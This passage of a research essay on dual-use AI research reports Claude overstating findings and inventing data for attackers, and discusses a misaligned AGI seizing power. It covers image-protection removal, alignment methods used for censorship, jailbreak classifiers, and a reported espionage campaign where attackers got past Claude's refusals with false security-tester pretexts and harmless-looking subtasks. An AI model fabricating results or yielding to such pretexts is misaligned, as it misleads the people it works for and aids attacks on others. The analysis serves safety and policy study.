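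The 99.98% figure refers to detecting protected pictures. If a company discards every protected picture it detects, an artist who wanted to stay out of the training data gets what they wanted. But detection could leave a person hiding from face recognition worse off, because the alteration shows that they tried to hide.

Removing protection no longer requires a specialised system. *Off-The-Shelf Image-to-Image Models Are All You Need To Defeat Image Protection Schemes* (2026) compares general-purpose image models with attacks designed for particular protections, including an attack on Mist. According to *How Well Is My Artwork Protected?* (November 2026), general-purpose models remove several protections, and related methods remove most current ones. Protections designed for older image editors also often fail against newer editors.

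*How Well Is My Artwork Protected?* also predicts how well protection will work on each artwork. This addresses a complaint by Hönig and colleagues that artists had no way to check how vulnerable they were. However, the predictions come from tests on Stable Diffusion 2.1, a model from 2022, and a forger today may use a better one.

*Beyond User-Side Defenses* (2026) moves part of the protection into the image model. The paper tests one base model, one protection tool and one attempt to remove the protection. It leaves open whether the approach would survive if someone cleaned the images first. The approach also requires the model's developer to cooperate, and forgers can choose a model whose developer didn't.

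### Whether users are better off knowing

Researchers who break these tools give similar reasons for publishing. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues argue that the tools create a "false sense of security", because some people post photos they would never otherwise have posted, believing that Fawkes will protect them. Hönig and colleagues make the same argument about artists, and add that protection makes the published art look worse. TU Darmstadt's *LightShed Presented at USENIX Security ’25* (2025) describes "a false sense of protection".

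The argument depends on what users believe and what they would otherwise do. Neither Radiya-Dixit and colleagues nor Hönig and colleagues surveyed users on these points. The Glaze Project replies that most artists know that protection is a continuing struggle, but it gives no survey results either. On its website, the project warns that Glaze is "not a permanent solution" and cites the work on face photos. On the same page, it assures artists that adding noise to an image does not break Glaze, but Hönig and colleagues found that noise significantly weakened it. An artist who read only that assurance could well trust Glaze too much.

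Some people may knowingly use a weak tool because, as Smart (2021) observes in *Addressing Privacy Threats from Machine Learning*, disguising one's data can also be a form of protest. The Glaze Project compares its tool to spam filters and antivirus software, which are useful although attackers sometimes beat them. The comparison works for a forger who gives up at the first obstacle, but less well for a determined one, because updating a spam filter stops future spam, while updating Glaze does not protect paintings already released.

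Publishing a tool's weakness helps users who have an alternative. Someone who shares holiday photos for fun can stop, or share them only with friends. Smart also lists collective boycotts, audits of companies and bans on particular uses of face recognition, and Radiya-Dixit and colleagues think legislation is the only real hope. Campaigns for these measures need accurate information, because a legislator who believes a free download solves the problem has less reason to act.

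A freelance illustrator who finds customers through an online portfolio has fewer choices. Taking the portfolio down could cost more than the forgeries would, and a new law may take years. Learning that Glaze is weak is unpleasant and of little use to this illustrator unless it leads to a better version before they post their next painting.

The case for publishing is also strong if breaking the tool is already easy, because forgers then learn little from the paper. Hönig and colleagues could make this argument well, as their methods needed only existing techniques and Glaze protected weakly against ordinary fine-tuning. The argument is harder to make for LightShed, because a single system that sorts and cleans images from several tools would be useful to a company with millions of pictures, even if forgers could already copy one artist at a time. Its developers seem to have recognised this,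 since LightShed's website offers the code only on request and only for research. Ahmad-Reza Sadeghi, one of the developers, hopes that attacks and protections will "co-evolve". That could help artists protect new work, but not pictures that companies have already collected.

The argument for publishing a break is weakest when the break is hard to carry out until someone publishes it, users have no alternative, and most of their pictures are already online. In software security, a warning usually comes with an update that makes existing users safe. An update to one of these tools protects only pictures posted later, so researchers can't rely on the usual reasons for disclosure.

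### A test for general robustness methods

Researchers who propose a general robustness method cannot claim to be warning users of protective tools unless they have checked whether the method defeats those tools. The check takes fairly little work for anyone who already trains image models. Albert and colleagues noted in 2021 that research on protective uses of attacks came almost exclusively from outside the core of the field, so some researchers may not know that they can run the check.

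A classifier needs a dataset that someone has made hard to learn from, and many versions of CIFAR-10 exist. Let *A* be accuracy on normal test pictures. The share of the protection that the new method undoes is

$$R=\frac{A_{\text{new, protected}}-A_{\text{ordinary, protected}}}{A_{\text{ordinary, clean}}-A_{\text{ordinary, protected}}}$$

where "new" and "ordinary" refer to the training method and "protected" and "clean" to the training data. In an invented example, ordinary training reaches 94% on clean data and 14% on protected data, and the new method reaches 78% on protected data. *R* is then 64/80, or 80%.

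The author should calculate the same figure for existing adversarial training. If existing training already reaches 76%, it undoes 77.5% of the protection, and the new method adds very little. If it reaches only 30%, it undoes 20%, and the new method has made a working protection nearly useless. Reporting only the 80% would hide this difference.

Testing a face recognition model requires photos altered with Fawkes or LowKey, so that the author can compare the model's error rates for protected and unprotected people. For image generators, people should judge the results, because Hönig and colleagues report that automatic measures of style are unreliable. They also showed only works by historical artists or by living artists who had given permission, which other authors can easily do too.

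The impact statement can give the result in two or three sentences that name the tools and their versions and compare the new method with existing ones. It can leave out settings that would help someone strip protection from other people's pictures. If the method defeats a tool that had worked until then, the author should tell the tool's developers before publication, as Hönig and colleagues did. A failure to defeat a tool is also worth reporting, but cautiously, because a slightly different fine-tuning script was probably enough to raise the score against Glaze from at most 10% to 30%.

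## Assessing training that makes chatbots follow rules

Alignment training gives a developer more control over what a chatbot will write. Whether this protects anyone depends on the rules. One developer may train a chatbot to refuse to help make nerve gas, and another may train it to refuse to answer questions about a massacre. Both use the same methods, and both want the rules to hold when users try to get round them. Researchers who improve these methods therefore have to consider misuse by developers as well as by users.

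### What the training maximises

The best-known method is reinforcement learning from human feedback. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, used it to turn OpenAI's GPT-3, which merely continued a text, into InstructGPT, which followed instructions. They paid contractors to rank between four and nine answers to the same prompt. They then trained a second model, the reward model, to predict the rankings. The reward model gives each answer *y* to a prompt *x* a score *r*(*x*, *y*), and the difference between two scores gives the probability that a person would prefer the first answer:

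$$P(y_1 \text{ preferred to } y_2)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2))}}$$

An answer that leads by one point should win 73% of the time, and one that leads by three points 95% of the time. Training then adjusts the chatbot to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D,\;y\sim\pi(\cdot|x)}\left[\,r(x,y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_0(y\mid x)}\right]$$

Here *D* is the set of prompts, π(*y* | *x*) is the probability that the chatbot gives answer *y* to prompt *x*, and π<sub>0</sub> is the model before this stage of training. The average of the logarithm is the divergence, which measures how far the chatbot has moved from the original model, and β sets how heavily that movement is penalized. Without the penalty, the chatbot might start producing strange text that the reward model scores too highly.

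The best chatbot under this objective multiplies the original model's probability of each answer by *e*<sup>*r*/β</sup> and rescales the results to add up to one. Suppose the original model answers a question accurately 90% of the time and refuses 10% of the time, and the reward model scores a refusal three points higher than the accurate answer. With β = 1, the odds of a refusal become (1/9) × *e*<sup>3</sup> ≈ 2.2, so the trained chatbot refuses 69% of the time. With β = 0.5, it refuses 98% of the time. The calculation is the same whether the question is how to make nerve gas or what soldiers did around Tiananmen Square in 1989.

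The objective has no term for whose preferences the reward encodes. If an owner hires different people to rank the answers, or gives them different instructions, only *r* changes. The change also takes little computation for anyone who already has a capable model. The two training stages for the largest InstructGPT model needed less than 2% of the computation that OpenAI had used to train GPT-3.

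### Two early warnings

In a section called "Who are we aligning to?", Ouyang and colleagues discussed whose preferences they had used. About 40 contractors supplied the demonstrations and rankings. Most spoke English and lived in the United States or Southeast Asia, and they agreed with one another about 73% of the time. OpenAI's researchers wrote the contractors' instructions, and its customers wrote most of the prompts. Ouyang and colleagues did not claim that any of these groups was the right source of preferences. They also noted that a customer might want a model that keeps people on a platform as long as possible, which those people may not want.

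The impact statement in "Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback", which introduced InstructGPT, mostly concerns users. It acknowledges that a model that follows instructions better is easier to misuse, for example to write convincing misinformation or abuse. The paper's experiments support this. InstructGPT usually obeyed harmful instructions, and when told to be as biased as possible, it produced more toxic text than GPT-3 models of the same size. The paper suggests that a company could keep a model on its own servers, watch for misuse and cut off offenders, but recognises that this would concentrate power in the company.

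Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*, replaced many of the human rankings with written principles. A model first criticised and revised its own answers according to the principles, and the researchers trained it on the revisions. Then a model, instead of people, picked the less harmful answer from each pair. People still ranked answers for helpfulness.

When some of the resulting chatbots became preachy, the researchers rewrote the principles to discourage accusatory replies, and the answers seemed to improve. With this method, an owner can change a chatbot's behaviour by editing a few sentences and training again, without recruiting people who share the owner's views.

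Bai and colleagues wrote that their methods "have a dual use" because they make it easier to train models that behave as their creators intend, including "pernicious systems". They added that developers who need less human feedback might release models that people have barely observed. This warning is better than most of the NeurIPS statements on attacks and defences because it covers harm by a model's owner, but it does not describe any pernicious system or identify who might build one.

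### Impact statements in 2026

*Towards Context-Invariant Safety Alignment for Large Language Models* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) addresses a common weakness in chatbots, which may refuse a plainly worded harmful request but comply when a user rewords it. The researchers collected several versions of each request. A program can check the answers to some versions, such as multiple-choice questions. The others need free-form answers, which another language model has to judge, and its judgments are less reliable.

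The method adds (*R*<sub>free</sub> − *R*<sub>checked</sub>)² to the quantity that training minimises, where *R* is the average penalty the chatbot receives on a version. This should make the two penalties equal, so that the chatbot behaves as well in free-form answers as in checked ones. The researchers hold *R*<sub>checked</sub> fixed in this term because training could otherwise close the gap by making the chatbot worse at the questions it already handles well.

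They tested the method on a fairly small open model, using prompts built differently from those in training. The model handled every version of a safety request correctly in 14% of cases without the method and 61% with it. A second training algorithm gave a similar gain, from 17% to 64%. GPT-5.2, a much larger commercial model, scored 26%, though it had not been trained on similar groups of prompts.

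The impact statement mentions a "theoretical risk" that people could use robust constraints to enforce malicious or biased aims. Wang, Yao and colleagues believe the benefits "far outweigh" this concern, but do not explain how they compared the two. Their own results could have helped with the comparison. If a censor trained a chatbot on forbidden questions in this way and saw a similar gain, a student who reworded a question would get past the rule much less often.

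The method might even suit a censor well, because it needs some questions with checkable answers, and a state with an official version of history has many of those. A censor could also manage with a poor judge. The researchers tried a very crude one that rewarded free-form answers just for containing refusal phrases. Ordinary training taught the model to exploit this judge, but the new method still taught it to handle requests safely.

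*Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering* (Morise, 2026) studies steering, which changes a model's behaviour without retraining by adding a small vector to its internal activity while it writes. Morise used a set of harmful answers and a set of harmless ones to compute a vector that makes a model safer, but warns that someone could reverse the vector's sign to make the model less safe. Morise recommends filtering the output as a precaution.

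An owner could also keep the sign and change the examples, replacing harmful and harmless answers with critical and loyal ones. The ethics section does not cover this. In either case, a filter offers no protection if the person steering the model also controls the filter.

### How the same methods serve censorship

In their ICML paper *Position*, Ball and Hackemann (2026) argue that the risk of alignment methods being misused is no longer theoretical. They consider censorship, which keeps information from people, and manipulation, which influences people, often without their knowledge. In their view, alignment methods are misused when the result violates internationally recognised human rights or serves a few powerful people at the expense of users who can neither see nor contest the decision.

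Unlike the NIST terminology, this definition covers misuse by owners. But its second part is very broad. It might include a company training its chatbot to favour its own products, which few people would equate with hiding a massacre.

Ball and Hackemann examine three stages at which a developer controls a model. The table gives their assessment of each.

| Stage | Intended use | Use by a censor | Computation needed | Depth of the change |
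|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering the training data | Remove unsafe or poor text | Remove facts or viewpoints | Very high | Fundamental, because the model never learns the material |
| Preference training | Make the model helpful and harmless | Teach it to refuse topics or favour a position | Moderate to high | Persistent, but further training can undo it |
| Control at run time | Give hidden instructions and block dangerous answers | Change the instructions or block political answers | Negligible to moderate | Superficial, but quick to change |

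Most of their cases come from China, and the facts come from journalists and other researchers. Chinese rules that took effect in August 2023 require generated content to reflect "socialist core values" and ban content that threatens national unity or harms the nation's image. Chatbots such as DeepSeek and Baidu's Ernie Bot refuse to discuss the Tiananmen Square massacre and promote the Communist Party's position on Taiwan.

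Chinese companies filter problematic material out of their training data and compile lists of forbidden keywords, according to a 2024 Financial Times article that Ball and Hackemann cite. The Chinese Communist Party's newspaper, the People's Daily, has produced a "mainstream values corpus" for training models. Censorship can also spread through data unintentionally. Researchers have found that Western models censor some answers to questions in simplified Chinese, because the available Chinese text already reflects what the government allows.

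For preference training, the Chinese regulator reportedly requires companies to prepare 20,000 to 70,000 questions that test whether a model's answers are "safe", along with 5,000 to 10,000 prompts that the model must refuse. About half of the prompts to be refused, or roughly 2,500 at minimum, concern political ideology and criticism of the Communist Party. By comparison, Ouyang and colleagues trained InstructGPT's reward model on 33,000 prompts of every kind.

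Financial Times journalists saw the Chinese model Yi-large write an answer critical of Xi Jinping and then replace it with a refusal, presumably because a run-time filter had reacted to the finished text. Ball and Hackemann's main example from outside China is Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI. Musk publicly promised to "fix" answers he disagreed with, and Grok's tone soon changed, apparently because of new hidden instructions. One instruction, to be more "politically incorrect", also led to antisemitic answers and praise of Hitler.

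These cases are good evidence that owners use their control over chatbots for political ends, but weaker evidence that alignment research has helped them do so. Keyword lists are older than chatbots, and anyone who runs a chatbot can edit its hidden instructions without knowing the research. The lists of prompts that a model must refuse have the closest link to alignment research, because training a model on them requires the sort of methods that alignment researchers develop.

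In the Yi-large case, the journalists saw the forbidden answer because training had not prevented it and the filter acted late. This suggests that with better training methods, they would have seen only a refusal or a bland reply.

### Two objections to the warning

Some people might conclude that alignment research should stop. Ball and Hackemann present a libertarian version of this view, in which adults should decide for themselves what to read. Nobody expects Microsoft to check every Word document for extremist pamphlets. On this view, jailbreaks are a safeguard for freedom, like the private networks people use to get round internet censorship.

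Ball and Hackemann reject a halt. They cite reports of suicides linked to poorly aligned chatbots, and argue that criminals and terrorists could do more harm with models that have no safeguards. The stakes also rise as AI systems act with less supervision. The comparison with Word is weak for another reason: Word contains no information on how to make a weapon. The comparison with private networks is stronger, because a working jailbreak can help a dissident. But it may also help a poisoner, and a developer who fixes it stops both from using it.

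Others might find the warning exaggerated, since a government that wants to censor AI can simply ban foreign models, and people in China cannot officially use Western ones. Ball and Hackemann do not address this objection, but a ban alone leaves a country without a useful chatbot. Reliable alignment training lets the government have a domestic chatbot that helps with homework and code while avoiding forbidden subjects, so censorship does less harm to the economy.

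The law may also protect people, at least in democracies. The European Union's AI Act and Digital Services Act restrict some kinds of manipulation and require companies to report on risks. Ball and Hackemann respond that such laws need independent courts and governments able to check what both domestic and foreign companies do. Many countries have no comparable laws. In the United States, the Constitution would probably stop the government from imposing censorship, but it might protect a private company that manipulates its own chatbot.

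Ball and Hackemann therefore want independent auditors to see how companies align their models, tests for suppressed information and political bias that work without the company's help, and enough competing models to give people a choice. Competition does little for users whose government permits only approved models, and audits require someone with the power to demand them. The tests seem the most useful proposal for such users. They wouldn't end the censorship, but researchers abroad could use them to reveal it in any model they can reach.

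The two researchers also ask their colleagues to discuss dual use more sincerely, and criticise ICML's ready-made impact sentence for encouraging superficial answers.

### Misalignment and misuse

In *Misalignment or misuse?*, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) consider the much larger dangers of artificial general intelligence (AGI), a hypothetical system that surpasses humans in virtually every kind of intellectual work. A misaligned AGI, whose goals differ from those its designers intended, might seize power because power helps with almost any goal. But if an AGI is aligned, the people who control it could use it to dominate everyone else. Aligning AGI may therefore reduce the risk of catastrophe from misalignment but increase the risk of catastrophe from misuse.

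Some philosophers treat this as a matter of definition, since a perfectly aligned system does whatever its operators want. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung disagree, because a system could in principle be aligned with everyone whose interests count morally, not just its operators. Alignment also comes in degrees, so a system might follow human goals closely enough not to seize power, but not closely enough for a would-be dictator to rely on it. Another system might be obedient enough to misuse but still dangerous by itself.

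Researchers distinguish a system that keeps its current goals from one that adopts new goals whenever its operators change their minds. The adaptable system is less likely to drift from what people want, but it is easier to misuse because it will carry out plans its operators think of later.

Whether alignment increases misuse therefore depends on the method, and they think several current methods probably do increase it. Without any alignment, a model is too unpredictable to use in a complicated plan. InstructGPT is a modest example of the difference alignment makes, since people preferred its answers to GPT-3's 85% of the time. Training for helpfulness and honesty makes a model more useful to someone with bad aims. Training for harmlessness counteracts this, but a little further training can undo its effect. Designers can use the same methods to give a model whatever goals they like, and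 a government can force them to do so.

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung call the matter "necessarily speculative", and their argument about catastrophe assumes a system far more powerful than people. But the basic mechanism does not require AGI, and they suggest that today's models may involve a milder form of the trade-off. They do not want alignment research to stop, because it may be worth doing even if it makes misuse more likely.

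They ask that technical papers on alignment include a short assessment of whether the method makes it easier for irresponsible or malicious people to misuse AI. They also ask that safety tests cover misuse by a model's designers and by people who steal it, as well as by ordinary users. Both requests are sensible, and Wang, Yao and colleagues would have had to say more about who might enforce malicious aims if they had included such an assessment.

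More surprisingly, they suggest robustness research as a way to ease the trade-off. They reason that robustness makes a model's behaviour more stable without choosing that behaviour, so it does not lead as directly to a catastrophe. It could also prevent users from misusing a model through jailbreaks. This is convincing if the original rules are good, but a censor would also want a model to follow the censor's rules reliably. They come close to this point in a footnote, which says that a perfectly robust system cannot be redirected if its designers chose its goals badly.

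### What a defence against jailbreaks can achieve

The case for resisting jailbreaks is clearest for knowledge that could help someone kill many people. Anthropic trains its Claude models to refuse questions about producing chemical and biological weapons, but such training doesn't stop every jailbreak. The company's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) therefore introduced an extra defence, classifiers that screen conversations with the model and block dangerous ones.

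The main target is universal jailbreaks, which work on many different questions. Suppose an attacker needs answers to eight questions, and each has an even chance of getting past the defence. If the chances are independent, all eight get through on average only once in 256 tries. A universal jailbreak removes this protection because an approach that gets one answer will probably get the rest.

People spent thousands of hours looking for a universal jailbreak for the prototype and found none, but the prototype refused too many harmless questions and needed a lot of computation. An updated version was more practical. According to Anthropic's *Next generation constitutional classifiers*, it raised the refusal rate for harmless questions by 0.38 percentage points and the computation needed by 23.7%. In a public contest that offered rewards for breaking the system, participants found one universal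 jailbreak.

Cunningham, Persic and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, describe the successor. United Nations University's *From catching bad words to understanding bad intent* explains how it works:

1. A very simple classifier reads the model's internal activity during every response and flags about 5.5% of exchanges. It costs almost nothing to run.
2. A larger classifier examines only the flagged exchanges.
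3. The system combines the two scores, with a weight of 55% for the simple classifier and 45% for the larger one, and decides whether to block the answer.

The new system needs a fortieth of the computation of the developers' baseline, a classifier that reads questions and answers together. Cunningham and colleagues report that during more than 1,700 hours of attempts to break the system, no attack got answers to all eight test questions in as much detail as an unprotected model would give. Outside groups, including the British and American governments' AI institutes, also tested versions of the system.

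The result is impressive, but it doesn't rule out attacks that got some of the eight answers. A few answers may not be enough to make a weapon that takes many steps, though one could be enough to commit a simpler crime.

The new system refuses 0.05% of real traffic, or 500 of every million exchanges. If ten exchanges in a million were dangerous, at least 490 of the refusals would be mistakes, mostly affecting people with legitimate questions about chemistry or biology. Those mistakes seem acceptable because the system makes it much harder to get help with a weapon.

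A defence can also do a lot of good without catching every dangerous question. If it catches one in 20, and the company bans users the first time they are caught, someone who needs 100 answers has a 99.4% chance of being caught before finishing (1 − 0.95<sup>100</sup>). This assumes that each question has an independent chance of being caught and that banned users cannot open another account.

This protection depends on the company running the model. Anyone who downloads a model can leave out the classifiers and retrain it to stop refusing. The strongest defence against misuse by users therefore works best when a few companies control the most capable models. Ouyang and colleagues mentioned this concentration of power in 2022.

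### Testing a method under a different rule

A censor could also use classifiers like these. The first stage takes little compute, which would make it much less expensive for a government to screen every conversation in a country. With few wrongful refusals, people asking for recipes or help with work would have little to complain about. The classifiers would be as likely to catch a student who asks 100 forbidden questions as a person trying to make a weapon.

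A single advance can both reduce misuse by users and increase the power of the chatbot's owner. Researchers can't remove the second effect by improving the method, because both effects come from making the chatbot obey its rules. But they can measure how much the method depends on what the rules say.

One way to test whether a training method could also enforce political rules is to train a model on a harmless made-up rule, such as never discussing a certain fictional war, and measure how often people can still get it to discuss the war. If the method enforces this rule as well as it enforces the ban on weapons advice, it would probably enforce a political rule too. As with protected pictures, the author should run the same test on existing methods for comparison. An increase from 14% to 61%, like the one Wang, Yao and colleagues measured for safety, would contribute seriously to censorship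 as well as to safety.

Some methods may be more specific. A defence that recognises recipes for dangerous chemicals by features peculiar to chemistry would do badly on the fictional war. Its author could reasonably claim a benefit with little risk of political misuse, but only after testing the defence on more than the intended rule.

It also matters whether users can tell that a chatbot is following a rule. If it openly refuses to discuss the war, they know something is missing and can look elsewhere, but they get no such clue if it changes the subject or gives a false account. Bai and colleagues wanted models to explain their objections instead of evading questions, and their chatbots were almost never evasive. Authors could report how often their method produces open refusals, evasions and falsehoods. Chatbot owners can still train for evasion, but authors needn't make it the default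 in the code they release.

The impact statement on context-invariant alignment could have used these results to be much more informative at the same length. It could have identified criminals as the users the method restrains and governments and companies as the owners it helps, with the Chinese rules as evidence that some of these owners want political censorship. It could also have included the gain under a made-up rule beside the gain in safety. The researchers might still have concluded that the benefits were larger, but readers could have judged the comparison for themselves.

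## Assessing reliability gains that also help people who misuse models

A more reliable model invents fewer facts and makes fewer mistakes in long tasks. A defence against jailbreaks restrains some users, but better reliability helps all of them, including a nurse who looks up a drug interaction and a thief who sorts stolen passwords. Researchers usually report reliability gains as a few percentage points on a benchmark, a standard set of test questions or tasks. How much those points matter to users depends largely on how long their tasks are and how well they can cope with failures.

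### Small gains over many steps

Suppose an agent must complete *n* steps in a row and gets each one right with probability *p*. If errors are independent and a single error ruins the task, the agent finishes with probability

$$P=p^{\,n}$$

Its chances of finishing are even when the number of steps is

$$n_{50}=\frac{\ln 0.5}{\ln p}\approx\frac{0.69}{1-p}$$

| Reliability per step | Chance of finishing 50 steps | Number of steps at which the chances are even |
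|---|---|---|
| 95% | 8% | 14 |
| 99% | 61% | 69 |
| 99.9% | 95% | 693 |

Halving an agent's error rate per step doubles the length of task it has a 50% chance of finishing. Raising the success rate per step from 99% to 99.5%, which may look trivial in a results table, increases the chance of finishing 50 steps from 61% to 78%.

Real agents don't meet either assumption exactly. Their errors often cluster, because an agent that lacks a skill fails wherever a task needs it. In the extreme case, an agent gets every step right in 95% of tasks and every step wrong in the rest. It still averages 95% reliability per step, but it finishes 95% of 50-step tasks instead of 8%.

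Agents can also recover from errors. An agent that makes an error in 5% of steps but notices and repairs four out of five of them does as well as one that makes an error in 1% of steps and can't recover. A paper on catching errors can therefore help a criminal as much as a paper on avoiding them. Poor recovery has held attackers back in the past. TechInformed's *AI still can't run reliable end-to-end cyberattacks without humans, report finds* describes agents that lost track of what they had done during long attacks and needed a person's help to get past simple errors.

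Attackers can often tolerate failed attempts. If an agent gets each step right 95% of the time and attacks 30 organisations, taking 50 steps for each, it will break into 2.3 of them on average and has a 91% chance of breaking into at least one. A hospital that used the same agent for a 50-step job on each of 30 patients would get about 28 of the jobs wrong. At 99%, the attacker breaks into about 18 organisations, while the hospital gets about 12 jobs wrong and still can't use the agent. Early gains in reliability may therefore help attackers before they help anyone who needs every result to be right. Later gains, from 99% to 99.9% and beyond, make the agent useful to the hospital.

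A failed attack may alert the target or lead the company that runs the model to close the attacker's account. The comparison assumes that failed attacks have no such consequences.

### How fast the tasks are getting longer

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, measures a model's "time horizon", the length of task it completes in half its attempts, based on how long a skilled person would take. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports that the horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found that it now doubles about every 3.6 months on METR's tasks, which mostly involve software. Public models reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. A forecast quoted in *I underestimated AI capabilities again* had given a middle estimate of 24 hours for the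 end of 2026.

In the simple formula, the horizon doubles when the error rate per step halves. If the horizon doubled every 3.6 months, the error rate would fall tenfold in a year, enough to raise the success rate per step from 99% to 99.9%.

Authors can use the trend to estimate the marginal contribution of a reliability method. If the method cuts the error rate per step from *e*<sub>old</sub> to *e*<sub>new</sub>, it is worth roughly

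$$3.6\times\log_2\frac{e_{\text{old}}}{e_{\text{new}}}\ \text{months}$$

of ordinary progress. A cut from 1% to 0.8% is worth a little over a month, and a cut from 1% to 0.1% is worth a year. An author who argues that criminals would soon have had the same ability anyway can at least say how soon. But the trend is itself the sum of many such improvements, so researchers as a group can't excuse their work by pointing to it.

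The doubling time of METR's time horizons is better established than the horizons themselves. As of January 2026, METR had measured human completion times for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and had estimated the rest. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but an error as large as the usual difference between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

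A horizon measured at 50% success is also a poor guide to work that has to succeed. If the formula held, a model with a 27-hour horizon would finish tasks of about nine hours 80% of the time and tasks of 23 minutes 99% of the time. Models may do even worse on ordinary work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared estimates derived from METR's trend with data on how staff at OpenAI and Google use AI. At 80% success, the estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's.

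Naam's objection applies well to messy research projects, where nobody can say exactly what counts as finished. It is probably weaker for hacking, because breaking into a system has a clear test of success, as METR's tasks do. An attacker with many targets can also tolerate a 50% success rate.

### Invented results in an espionage campaign

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes how a group used the company's coding agent, Claude Code, against roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic detected the campaign in mid-September 2025, attributed it to a group sponsored by the Chinese state and confirmed a handful of successful break-ins.

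The attackers told Claude that they worked for legitimate security firms and were testing defences. They also split the attack into small technical jobs that each looked harmless on their own. Claude searched the targets' networks for weaknesses, wrote code to exploit them, tried stolen passwords and sorted the stolen data. People chose the targets and decided when to break in, when to use stolen passwords to get further into a network, and which data to take.

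Claude frequently overstated its findings to the attackers who were using it, and occasionally made up data. It reported login details that didn't work and presented public information as critical discoveries. The attackers therefore had to check everything it reported, which Anthropic considered an obstacle to fully autonomous cyberattacks. If training had made Claude invent less, the attackers' work would have been easier.

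Anthropic did not count the invented results or link any failed break-in to one, so it is less clear how much they hindered the attackers. Its examples suggest that checking was fairly quick. In one, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a weakness, while a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing and approving the work. In another, Claude took two to six hours to copy and sort a database, and the person took five to twenty minutes. However, both attacks worked, and the attackers may have wasted much more time on false leads elsewhere.

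The case shows that unreliability can make attackers do some extra work. It can't show how many others gave up because a model kept misleading them, since people who give up leave little evidence. Anthropic sees only what people do with Claude, and it has a commercial interest in presenting its model as capable and its monitoring as effective. It inferred from the pace and volume of requests that AI did 80% to 90% of the tactical work. Security experts outside the company doubted this figure, according to PC Gamer's *Anthropic reports the first 80-90% 'AI-orchestrated' cyber espionage campaign*.

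### How attackers dealt with errors in 2026

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. By then, every class of attacker it investigated, from state agencies to individuals, had adopted the way of working seen in the espionage campaign. Several had also automated the checking.

A Russian-speaking criminal had agents retest each finding to check whether it gave access before adding it to a report. A French-speaking activist, apparently working alone, used agents to vet findings from different AI models. A group that included two undergraduates and was probably based in Changsha, China, told its agents to provide evidence for each suspected weakness. It tested its attack code on laboratory copies of the target product and revised the code until it worked. The group used one workflow to find more than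 a dozen possible new flaws in network equipment in one month.

These checks are possible because testing on a computer is quick and cheap. For example, attackers can find out whether a stolen password works by trying to log in. Attackers who can test every result have less need for a model that is right the first time, so a paper that reduces invented results may help them less than the espionage case suggests. It would still save them time and computing costs, and their targets would get fewer warnings from failed attempts.

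Less skilled criminals have more to gain from reliability. *Beyond Autonomous Attacks*, from the American think tank CSIS, describes a service that sells malicious code written by AI for as little as $300. The output of such tools often contains significant errors, and inexperienced buyers frequently can't recognise them. Anthropic studied 832 accounts it had banned for cyber misuse by March 2026 and found that the most dangerous users now stood out for orchestration, or how well they organised AI into a working operation, rather than for technical skill. If models become reliable enough to need little organising or checking, this difference between users will shrink too.

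Anthropic selected the cases in its September report because they were notable, so the cases don't show how many attackers check their results. People still chose the targets and reviewed the stolen data. Besides hacking, the report describes users who built surveillance systems to identify and monitor dissidents, and a model that makes fewer mistakes is more useful to them.

### Whether safety scores measure anything but ability

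An author might answer that a reliability method makes models safer, and point to a better score on a safety benchmark. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, investigated what such scores measure. They define safetywashing as presenting general improvements in AI as progress on safety. Their method had three steps:

1. They collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 tests of general ability, including mathematics, common sense and medical exam questions.
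2. They put the tests on a common scale and found the weighted combination of scores along which the models differed most. This combination accounted for about 71% of the variation and gave each model a single capability score.
3. They ranked the models by capability and by each safety benchmark, and calculated how well the two rankings agreed. A correlation of 100% means that the rankings are identical, and −100% means that one is the reverse of the other.

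They arranged every safety benchmark so that a higher score meant a safer model. The table gives some of the results.

| What the benchmark measures | Correlation with general capability |
|---|---|
| Avoiding common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 81.2% |
| Answering correctly despite typos, paraphrases and irrelevant sentences (AdvGLUE) | 65.5% |
| Having confidence that matches accuracy | 20.1% (with accuracy on one general knowledge test) |
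| Resisting jailbreaks, in three tests | −28.4% to −42.8% |
| Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons, chemical weapons or cyberattacks | −81.1% to −87.5% |

The tests of general ability had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another. TruthfulQA, though known as a measure of honesty, ranked the models much as another test of ability would. Medical knowledge was even harder to separate from capability because it was part of the capability score. More capable models also knew more that could help someone build a weapon or attack a computer. An author who counts factual accuracy as a safety benefit should therefore check whether dangerous knowledge increases along with it.

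The correlations compare different models, however, and an author usually wants to know how one method changes one model. Training a model to stop inventing references, for example, might not change its knowledge of weapons. The weakest jailbreak correlation, −28.4%, could also easily be due to chance, since the sample has only 26 models. Ren and colleagues recommend reassessing benchmarks as training methods change, and today's models differ greatly from those of 2024. Authors can avoid much of this uncertainty by testing the same model on both dangerous and useful tasks before and after applying their method.

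An improvement can be useful to criminals even if it correlates weakly with capability. How well a model's confidence matched its accuracy had little to do with how accurate it was, so research on confidence looks like progress on safety that is distinct from progress on capability. But if Claude had flagged which of its stolen passwords were doubtful, the spies would have had much less checking to do.

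### Who needs accurate answers

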